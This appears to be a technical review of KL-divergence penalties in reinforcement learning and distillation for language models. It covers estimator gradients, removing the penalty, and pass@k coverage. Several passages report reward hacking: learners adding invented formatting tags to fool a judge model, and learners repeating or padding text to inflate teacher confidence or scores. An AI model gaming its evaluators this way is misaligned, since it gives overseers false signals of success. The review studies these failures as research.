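Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, which predicts actions by measuring how similar a situation is to the demonstrated ones. With a single demonstration of an action a₀, a prior variance of 1, and a similarity k between 0 and 1, the predicted mean is k · a₀ and the variance is 1 − k². The variance is 0.02 at a similarity of 0.99 and 0.99 at a similarity of 0.1, so for the same gap between means, the penalty pulls about 50 times harder in the familiar situation. A constant β therefore acts like a weight that adapts to each situation.

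On the door task, the learner reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, using 25 demonstrations. The best earlier method needed four times as many interactions and was less stable.

A further test showed that the variance was responsible. Every reference used the Gaussian process's mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself, and only the variances differed. The learner reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process's own variance, but with variances from neural networks it reached at most 20% and then got worse. An overconfident reference can therefore leave the learner performing far worse than the reference itself.

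The collapse isn't always this damaging. On a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations, groups of neural networks were competitive with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process did best overall, and it did just as well with a single demonstration. Its main drawback is that its evaluation time grows with the square of the number of data points. With 15,000 data points, each stage of training on the running task took 46.5 seconds instead of 12.

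### Language-model teachers on unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation has a similar problem, because the teacher guides the learner on text that the learner wrote. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured how the teacher's accuracy changes along this text. A 1.5-billion-parameter learner began answering AIME problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher took over at different points. According to the fitted curves, the teacher would solve about 70% of the problems if it took over at the start, but only 48% after 14,000 tokens from the learner. If the learner had already gone through distillation, the teacher would solve 31% after the same number of tokens.

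Some of this decline would happen with any teacher, because long text contains more mistakes and probably comes from harder problems. But the teacher remained much more confident when continuing its own text, so the unfamiliar text was probably part of the cause.

Unlike the overconfident clones, this teacher became less certain as the learner's text grew longer. If it gave every token the same probability, it would provide no guidance. Liu and colleagues argue that the learner would then reinforce its own habits. That conclusion seems wrong, because minimizing reverse KL toward a uniform teacher is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus, which should make the learner more random.

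Their remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next one. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter learner's average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, for different limits on answer length during training:

| Maximum length (tokens) | Ordinary distillation | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
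| 39,000 | 35.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary distillation gained almost nothing from longer answers, while the added reward helped most when the length limit was highest. When Liu and colleagues made the added reward ten times stronger, the learner began repeating itself, which raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

### Teachers that favor bad text

Repetition can score well even without that extra reward. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one that had only been pretrained. They limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training and tested the models on AIME problems:

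| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Learner before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Learner after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Before distillation, Cui and colleagues ranked the learner's answers by the average gap between the teacher's and the learner's log-probabilities. The top-ranked answers were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. The teacher almost never wrote such text itself. These answers probably ranked highly because repeated text is easy to predict, so the teacher gives each further repetition a high probability even though it would rarely have started repeating itself. In another teacher-learner pair, where distillation worked well, the top-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct.

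Averaging over tokens can make the problem worse, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. Suppose a wrong answer has 500 tokens and a total score of −50, for an average of −0.1 per token. Adding 4,500 tokens of filler to which both models assign the same probabilities raises the average to −0.01. The learner can therefore reduce the penalty for a bad answer by making it longer.

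Cui and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring answers that reached the length limit, a simpler filter than the gates described earlier. The learner's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though the filter left only about 10% of the sampled answers for training. A learner first trained on worked examples avoided the collapse and averaged 16.4%, although it was also better to begin with.

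A larger teacher didn't help. Without the filter, teachers with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters produced learners that averaged 10.2%, 10.4% and 10.5%.

Wang and colleagues found that a stronger teacher can even give slightly worse results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with two teachers and averaged its scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Learner's score | Learner's score with clipping |
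|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 |

Clipping, which limits how much any one token can affect the update, nearly closed the gap. With a learner already trained to follow instructions, the stronger teacher led to a better average on four competitions, 34.4 compared with 33.4. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clearer result is that the stronger teacher's 15-point advantage in its own score didn't carry over to the learner.

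Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing the teacher's ratings of the learner's right and wrong answers. Relative to the learner's own probabilities, the stronger teacher rated wrong answers higher than right ones throughout training. But the learner's average score rose from 4.5 to 28.1 in those runs, so the teacher's advice can't have been harmful overall. The comparison can also favor wrong answers simply because the learner is more confident when it is right.

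### Estimating KL from samples

Even with a good reference, training has to estimate the divergence. A language model can write far too many different answers to add them all up, so training programs usually sample answers from the learner and use the probabilities of the sampled tokens. For a sampled action a, let ρ = π_ref(a)/π(a). John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

- k1 = −ln ρ
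- k2 = ½ · (ln ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The average of k1 is the reverse KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. The k3 estimator adds ρ − 1 to k1, and this term averages zero because Σ π(a) · π_ref(a)/π(a) = 1. k3 therefore has the same average as k1, but it is never negative.

In the first section's example, the reference picks left 90% of the time, the learner picks each direction half the time, and the true divergence is 0.511:

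| Estimator | Value for left | Value for right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

k3 varies much less than k1 here, which makes it a better measurement from a few samples. It can become very noisy, however, when the learner rarely takes actions that the reference often takes.

### The right average with the wrong gradient

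Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average doesn't necessarily have the right gradient. Changing the learner affects both how often it samples each action and the value of the estimator for that action. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

∇ Σ π(a) · k(a) = Σ π(a) · k(a) · ∇ ln π(a) + Σ π(a) · ∇k(a)

Some training programs subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, which computes only the first term. Others put the estimator in the loss and differentiate it directly, which computes only the second. Both methods give a coefficient times ∇ ln π(a), the direction that makes action a more likely. The penalty lowers the action's probability when the coefficient is positive and raises it when the coefficient is negative.

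Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derive the average effects of k1 and k3, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, add k2:

| Estimator and placement | Coefficient | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −ln ρ | reverse-KL penalty, as intended |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | none |
| k2 in the loss | −ln ρ | reverse-KL penalty, as intended |
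| k3 in the loss | 1 − ρ | forward-KL penalty |
| k3 in the reward | ρ − 1 − ln ρ | reverse-KL penalty minus forward-KL penalty |

With k1 in the loss, the reference drops out of the gradient because its probabilities don't depend on the learner. This leaves only ∇ ln π(a), which averages to zero and so contributes only noise. k2 overestimates the divergence in the example, but for a single decision its average gradient exactly matches that of the divergence. For text, a penalty in the reward can also count the divergence of later tokens against an earlier choice, which a loss computed separately for each token doesn't do.

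GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. Its gradient, (1 − ρ) · ∇ ln π(a), averages to −Σ π_ref(a) · ∇ ln π(a), which is the gradient of the forward KL. A program that reports a reverse-KL penalty may therefore be applying a forward-KL one. In the earlier example with actions A and B, with β at 0.1, the learner would pick the better action 75% of the time under the forward-KL penalty, instead of 36% under the reverse-KL penalty.

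Using k3 in the loss also changes the size of individual updates. If the learner makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, the correct coefficient is ln 100, or 4.6, but k3 gives 0.99. If the learner makes a token 1/100 as likely, the correct coefficient is −4.6, but k3 gives −99. These very large updates are occasional because the learner rarely samples such unlikely tokens.

Putting k3 in the reward can push the learner away from the reference. Suppose the learner picks right 90% of the time, while the reference still picks left 90% of the time. The k3 penalty is 1.31 for right and 5.80 for left, so it discourages left, the direction the reference prefers.

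### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

Training programs often generate a large batch of answers and make several updates from it. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, π_old, so a plain average over them no longer gives the current learner's divergence. To correct for this, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the ratio w = π(a)/π_old(a).

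The ratio makes the average match the current learner. Because w also depends on the learner, differentiating the product restores the missing term:

∇(w · k3) = w · [(ρ − 1 − ln ρ) + (1 − ρ)] · ∇ ln π(a) = w · (−ln ρ) · ∇ ln π(a)

The two errors cancel and leave the correct coefficient, so −99 becomes −4.6. The correction applies to each token given the preceding text, which still comes from the older policy.

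*DeepSeek-V3.2* says that the original gradient gave unlimited weight to tokens the learner had made very unlikely, and that the resulting noise built up and made training unstable. DeepSeek introduced the correction along with several other stabilizing changes, so the model's results don't show how much the correction contributed.

### Comparing the placements in practice

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues compared the placements by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1:

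- k1 in the reward was stable and gave the best test scores.
- k3 in the loss was also stable but scored lower.
- k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, including every Llama run except the one with β = 0.1.
- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.

At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward outperformed using k3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions with the Qwen model, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science with the Llama model.

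Some of this advantage may come from weaker regularization rather than from the placement itself. Lower values of β scored better with both placements, so a placement that constrained the learner less at the same β would also have scored higher. Comparing runs that ended at the same distance from the reference would separate the two explanations.

Another experiment suggests that k3 works well when its gradient is correct. Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, so the gradient included both terms from the product rule. At β = 0.1, this outperformed k3 in the loss alone. It also scored highest of all the versions on the science questions.

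Shah and colleagues also trained on answers from policies several updates old. In a number puzzle, with β = 0.005, training was again stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two placements or no penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.5. With the k1 estimator in the loss, the training curves were almost the same as with no penalty. k2 in the loss kept the learner closer to the reference than k3 did, and reward varied less. The same β therefore gave anything from no restraint to strong restraint, depending on the estimator.

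### Consequences for schedules and controllers

With k3 in the loss, annealing β in effect anneals a forward-KL penalty, so it is more important that β reaches zero. The earlier result that m phases with resets are equivalent to one phase at β/m assumes reverse KL. DeepSeek-R1's training used k3 in the loss, so the equivalent weight of 0.00004 is only a rough guide.

A controller can make a faulty penalty worse. Suppose Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts the coefficient β of a penalty that uses k1 in the loss. When the divergence exceeds the target, the controller raises β by up to 2% per update, but the penalty still has no average effect on the learner. If the divergence stays well above the target, β grows about a thousandfold in 350 updates, and the noise from the penalty grows with it.

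An overconfident clone can also mislead a controller by producing a few extreme divergences that dominate the average. If one situation in a hundred has a divergence of 1,297 nats and the rest have 0.1, the average is about 13 nats. A controller with a target of 1 nat would raise β everywhere, although the learner is already very close to the reference in 99% of situations. Checking the median as well as the average would reveal the problem.

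A program can use different estimators to measure the divergence and to apply the penalty. It can measure with k3, which usually varies less, and apply the penalty with k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

Even an accurate divergence may not reveal that the reference is bad. Cui and colleagues found that the training loss settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one. A rule that removes the teacher when the loss stops improving would have missed the collapse, but counting the answers that reached the length limit would have revealed it.

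## Weakening or removing the penalty in language-model training

The simplest way to remove the penalty is to set its coefficient, β, to zero and leave it there, as many developers of reasoning models now do. They lose whatever the penalty was protecting, and how much that matters depends mostly on the reward. The original model still constrains the learner somewhat, because the learner starts as a copy of it and learns only from its own answers.

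### A small penalty that undid earlier training

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested the effect of removing the penalty partway through training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning, and also used it as the reference. After a first stage with β = 0.001, they continued training twice from the same saved learner, once with β still at 0.001 and once with β at zero.

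In the second stage, the learner trained with the penalty returned toward the model it had started from, and its divergence from that reference fell rapidly toward zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition stopped improving much, while the learner without a penalty kept improving. He and colleagues therefore set β to zero in every stage for the models they released.

The penalty's strong effect is surprising because, as with DeepSeek-R1, a weight as small as β = 0.001 should hardly change the optimal policy. The cause may be that He et al. put the k3 estimator in the loss, which occasionally produces very large updates, but they didn't test this explanation.

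Even with a constant β, the penalty's effect can grow relative to the reward's as the learner improves. When all the answers to a prompt are right, GRPO's advantages are zero and only the penalty acts. If that happens on 80% of prompts, the reward contributes to the updates on only 20% of prompts, but the penalty still applies to all of them. To avoid this imbalance, He and colleagues discarded prompts whose answers were all right. Keeping them would in effect raise β over time.

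He and colleagues ran the comparison on one model and published the AIME results only as curves. They also didn't try making the first-stage learner the new reference, which would have removed the pull toward the original model while keeping the penalty.

They also used other safeguards in training. For the main models, they made only one update from each batch of answers, because reusing a batch made the learner's choices lose their randomness too early. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. With a constant weight of 0.0001 on the bonus, the randomness still disappeared, and at 0.0005 or more it eventually grew out of control and ruined the model. They therefore used a controller that raised the weight by 0.005 whenever entropy was below a target of 0.2 and lowered it by the same amount when entropy was above the target. The bonus was active only when entropy was at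 or below the target. It keeps the learner exploring without tying it to the original model.

### Which developers have dropped it

Early evidence favored a moderate penalty. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT with a reward model based on human preferences and found that penalty weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor results. Without a penalty, the policy could exploit flaws in the reward model, while a weight of 2 prevented most learning.

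Developers began weakening or removing the reference penalty when they trained models with rewards that a program can check. In 2025, two openly published training systems for mathematical reasoning, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, dropped it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it to stabilize training. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

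Not all developers have dropped the penalty, however. *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), a report on applying reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, describes a run that failed completely without it. One program generated the answers and another computed the updates, and the two gave slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Without the penalty, this gap grew without limit, the learner's entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

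This result is compatible with the Skywork one. In *Ring-Zero*, the penalty prevented a technical failure in a very large training system. The Skywork learner remained stable without it, perhaps because of the other safeguards. Directly correcting the mismatch between the two programs might prevent the same failure without holding the learner near the original model, but a developer who removes the penalty should have another way to keep training stable.

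### How reward quality changes the result

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty under a reliable reward and an unreliable one. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the reliable reward, a program checked the final answer and its format. For the unreliable one, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the correctness check and rated each answer from 1 to 5. This model saw the true answer, so it only had to check whether the learner's answer matched.

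The table gives accuracy on test problems. The last column is for the paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients instead of divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward and learner size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
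| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the smaller model scored about 8 points lower with the KL penalty than without it, and the larger model scored about the same either way. When a judge model scored the answers instead, removing the penalty made the larger model's accuracy fall from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, while the same model trained with a penalty reached 55.5%. In the judged runs without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply even as accuracy fell, because the models being trained learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that led the judge to accept wrong answers.

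The other gaps are less clear. Each result for the smaller model averages three runs, and the KL penalty's 3.5-point advantage under the judge is about as large as the variation between runs. The results for the larger model have no error estimates, though a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 8-point drop under the reliable reward also depends on β. As β approaches zero, results with the penalty should approach those without it, so a smaller β would probably have led to a smaller drop.

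Training with a reward model gave a similar pattern. In the AlpacaFarm experiments described earlier, removing the KL penalty lowered the win rate against reference answers by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points for the smallest, middle and largest models. Without the penalty, the smallest model gained nothing from reinforcement learning, even though Ackermann and colleagues stopped runs early to limit the damage.

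Training can also go wrong when a program computes the reward, though less severely. The GSM8K reward included points for format, which are easier to earn than those for correctness, and the unpenalized learner focused too much on format. In another run, on harder math problems, Ackermann and colleagues divided the test questions into five groups by how often the original model solved them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy without any regularization rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These changes are small, and this test didn't include a KL penalty.

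The gradient penalty did best in all four GSM8K comparisons. Since it doesn't use a reference, developers may be able to protect against a flawed reward without limiting how far the learner can move from the original model. Like resets, though, it should protect best against narrow errors in the reward.

### What pass@k measures

Even without a penalty, the learner may remain limited by what the original model could do. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt,

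pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. For large k, it measures how many problems the model can solve within k attempts, which researchers call its coverage.

Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99.4% to 50.5%. The trained model is better for someone who asks once, but the original is better for someone who can generate 100 answers and check them all automatically.

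### The case that training mostly reweights old abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared original and trained models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

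The narrowing happened even without a reference penalty. Yue and colleagues removed the KL term from their own training runs so that it wouldn't restrict learning. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, so training had made only some of the original model's occasional successes reliable.

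Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. One might expect the opposite, since the penalty should help the learner keep the original model's variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicted that a very small β would fail to preserve variety in practice, but that doesn't explain why a penalty would do worse than none. Yue and colleagues report only this one comparison, so it isn't strong evidence that KL penalties generally reduce coverage, but it is a reason not to assume that they preserve it.

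Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, looked at which individual questions a model gained and lost. They gave the original and trained models the same number of attempts, usually thousands, at 3,404 questions, and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows two of the trained models:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained model solved | Only original solved | Neither solved |
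|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |

Both models lost more than three times as many questions as they gained. If training hadn't changed any success rates, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. NVIDIA trained the ProRL model with a reference penalty and periodic resets, whereas the released Skywork model had no reference penalty. The two models started from models of different sizes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but a net loss is evidently possible with or without it.

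The losses were small compared with the gains in reliability. On a difficult graph-coloring task, ProRL training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. The model solved every question within 2,048 attempts both before and after training. On a task of counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28% but lowered the share of questions solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

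### Lucky guesses at large k

When k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, a poor model can look capable. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a more than 99.9% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that the original model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first version of ProRL. The difference is three problems out of 30, and a model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to guess correctly.

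Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to difficult problems. On an easier benchmark, the original model solved 25 of the hardest solvable problems and gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same loss of coverage in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the whole effect at a few hundred attempts, though they could matter much more at several thousand. Wen and colleagues (2026), whose work Cheng and colleagues discuss, found that judging the reasoning as well as the final answer can change these comparisons.

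Wu and colleagues also tested coverage without relying on guessing, by measuring the probability that the original and trained models assigned to solutions written by stronger models. For AIME 2024 questions that ProRL no longer solved, the typical probability of each token in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions fell from 59% to 47% after training. For questions it newly solved on another benchmark, the figure rose from 61% to 72%. However, the probabilities also fell for problems that neither model could solve, so part of the decline may reflect a general narrowing of style.

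### Evidence that training can widen coverage

The 2025 ProRL paper reached a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that coverage shrinks mainly in subjects where the original model is already well trained, such as mathematics, and that long runs of reinforcement learning can greatly expand it elsewhere. Four of its authors later worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which did find some gains of this kind. On three puzzle tasks, the first ProRL model outperformed the original model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

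In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics improved both measures. The model went from solving 3.8% of problems on one attempt to solving 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose by 17 points to 51.0%. Coverage on a set of programming problems moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code together.

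These results are compatible because pass@k is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in k attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 1% to 87%. The reverse change on another problem lowers that chance from 87% to 1%. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can gain or lose coverage in this way just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has.

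An increase in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the learner acquired a new ability. The difference between gaining an ability and reweighting existing ones is partly a matter of definition, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and any improvement is reweighting if even the smallest probabilities count. Yet raising a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten would give the model an ability that nobody could have used before. The practical question is how rare a good answer can be before training fails to find it.

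Yue and colleagues also measured the limits of particular methods and models. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they acknowledged that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many turns might give different results.

### Why the starting model matters without a penalty

The mathematics of ordinary gradient training helps explain why coverage can shrink with no penalty. Suppose a model stores a separate weight W for each complete answer, and an answer's probability is its weight divided by the total. With exact gradients and very small steps, the weights change at the rate

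d ln W(a)/dt = π(a) · (r(a) − E[r]).

How fast an answer's probability grows in training depends on how good the answer is and how likely it already is, so common good answers gain probability faster than equally good rare ones.

In the earlier example with three actions, B and C both earn 1.0, but the original model picks B 0.9% of the time and C 0.1%. Dividing B's growth rate by C's gives

dW_B / W_B² = dW_C / W_C²,

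so 1/W_C − 1/W_B stays constant throughout training. It starts at 1/0.001 − 1/0.009, or about 889. As B's weight grows without limit, C's weight can rise only to 1/889, or about 0.0011, which is barely above where it started. C's probability therefore goes to zero.

This is the same collapse that Cheng and colleagues describe for reasoning strategies. In theory, even a tiny positive penalty would prevent it. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in their comparison at β = 0.001, so real training evidently doesn't follow the idealized result closely. Real networks share parameters among answers, and training stops long before it reaches the limit.

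Worse, training can suppress the best answer while average reward is rising. Suppose one answer earns 1.0 and has a probability of 10%, and another earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%. The remaining 40% is spread thinly over a huge number of worthless answers. The average reward is 0.55, so the two good answers' log-weights initially grow at these rates:

- Best answer: 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.55) = 0.045
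- Second-best answer: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.175

The second-best answer's probability grows almost four times as fast, which lowers the probability of the best answer as well as the worthless ones. By the time average reward reaches 0.897, the best answer's probability has fallen from 10% to about 0.16%. It will eventually recover, but very slowly, because its growth rate is proportional to its small probability. Someone watching the reward would see a steady rise followed by a long plateau.

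*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse and proves that it can be extreme. The paper constructs a problem in which the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. During training, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward the developer will accept. The number of training steps grows at least as fast. This happens even with exact gradients, so noisy sampling isn't the cause.

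A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. For the learner to get within ε of the best reward, β has to be small, roughly in proportion to ε. A penalty that small does little until the best answer has become extremely rare. The penalty then pushes the learner back toward that answer, but the update multiplies this push by the answer's current probability, so the correction is weak while the answer is rare.

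Huang and colleagues address this problem with a strong penalty and repeated resets of the reference. In the example above, a penalty of β = 1 would raise the best answer from 10% to 14% by the end of the first phase, because the best penalized policy always gives the better of two answers higher odds against the other than the reference does. Each later phase multiplies the best answer's odds against the second-best by e^0.1, about 1.11. Progress is slow, but the best answer never has to become rare first. For simplified models with fixed internal features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and updates this approach needs depends on how often the original model produces a best answer. The constructed problem is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often coverage collapse limits real language models.

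### Reaching answers the original model rarely gives

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied the original model's chance of producing a particular film quotation. They rewarded only the complete quotation, apart from a penalty for length. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller Qwen model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Reinforcement learning failed with models first trained to avoid the quotation, but was fast with models first trained to produce it more often.

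A 0.5% chance is one success in 200 attempts, so the smaller model might have succeeded with larger batches or a longer run. The result still shows that removing a penalty isn't enough if the learner almost never produces an answer worth rewarding.

Clay and colleagues report that models can learn behavior that initially has a negligible probability if the reward is accurate and detailed enough. For the quotation, they gave partial credit, with higher rewards for texts that needed fewer changes to match the target. A model can then improve in small steps, each of which makes the next more likely. Partial credit is harder to design for real problems, where nobody may know which partial solutions lead to a full one, and a model can exploit a poorly designed scheme like any other flawed reward.

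Another approach applies the penalty only to right answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples answers from the reference and the learner and gives wrong ones a weight of zero. If the reference gets 4 of 16 answers right, each of those 4 has a weight of one quarter. The penalty then compares how the two models distribute their right answers, so the learner can abandon the reference's mistakes without penalty but is discouraged from losing its various correct solutions. This can preserve coverage, but it can't supply a solution that neither model samples.

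Training on solutions from outside the learner can increase coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues measured this as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. They found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had higher pass@k than its original at every k they tested, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same 7-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Supervised training on worked solutions maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning with DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).
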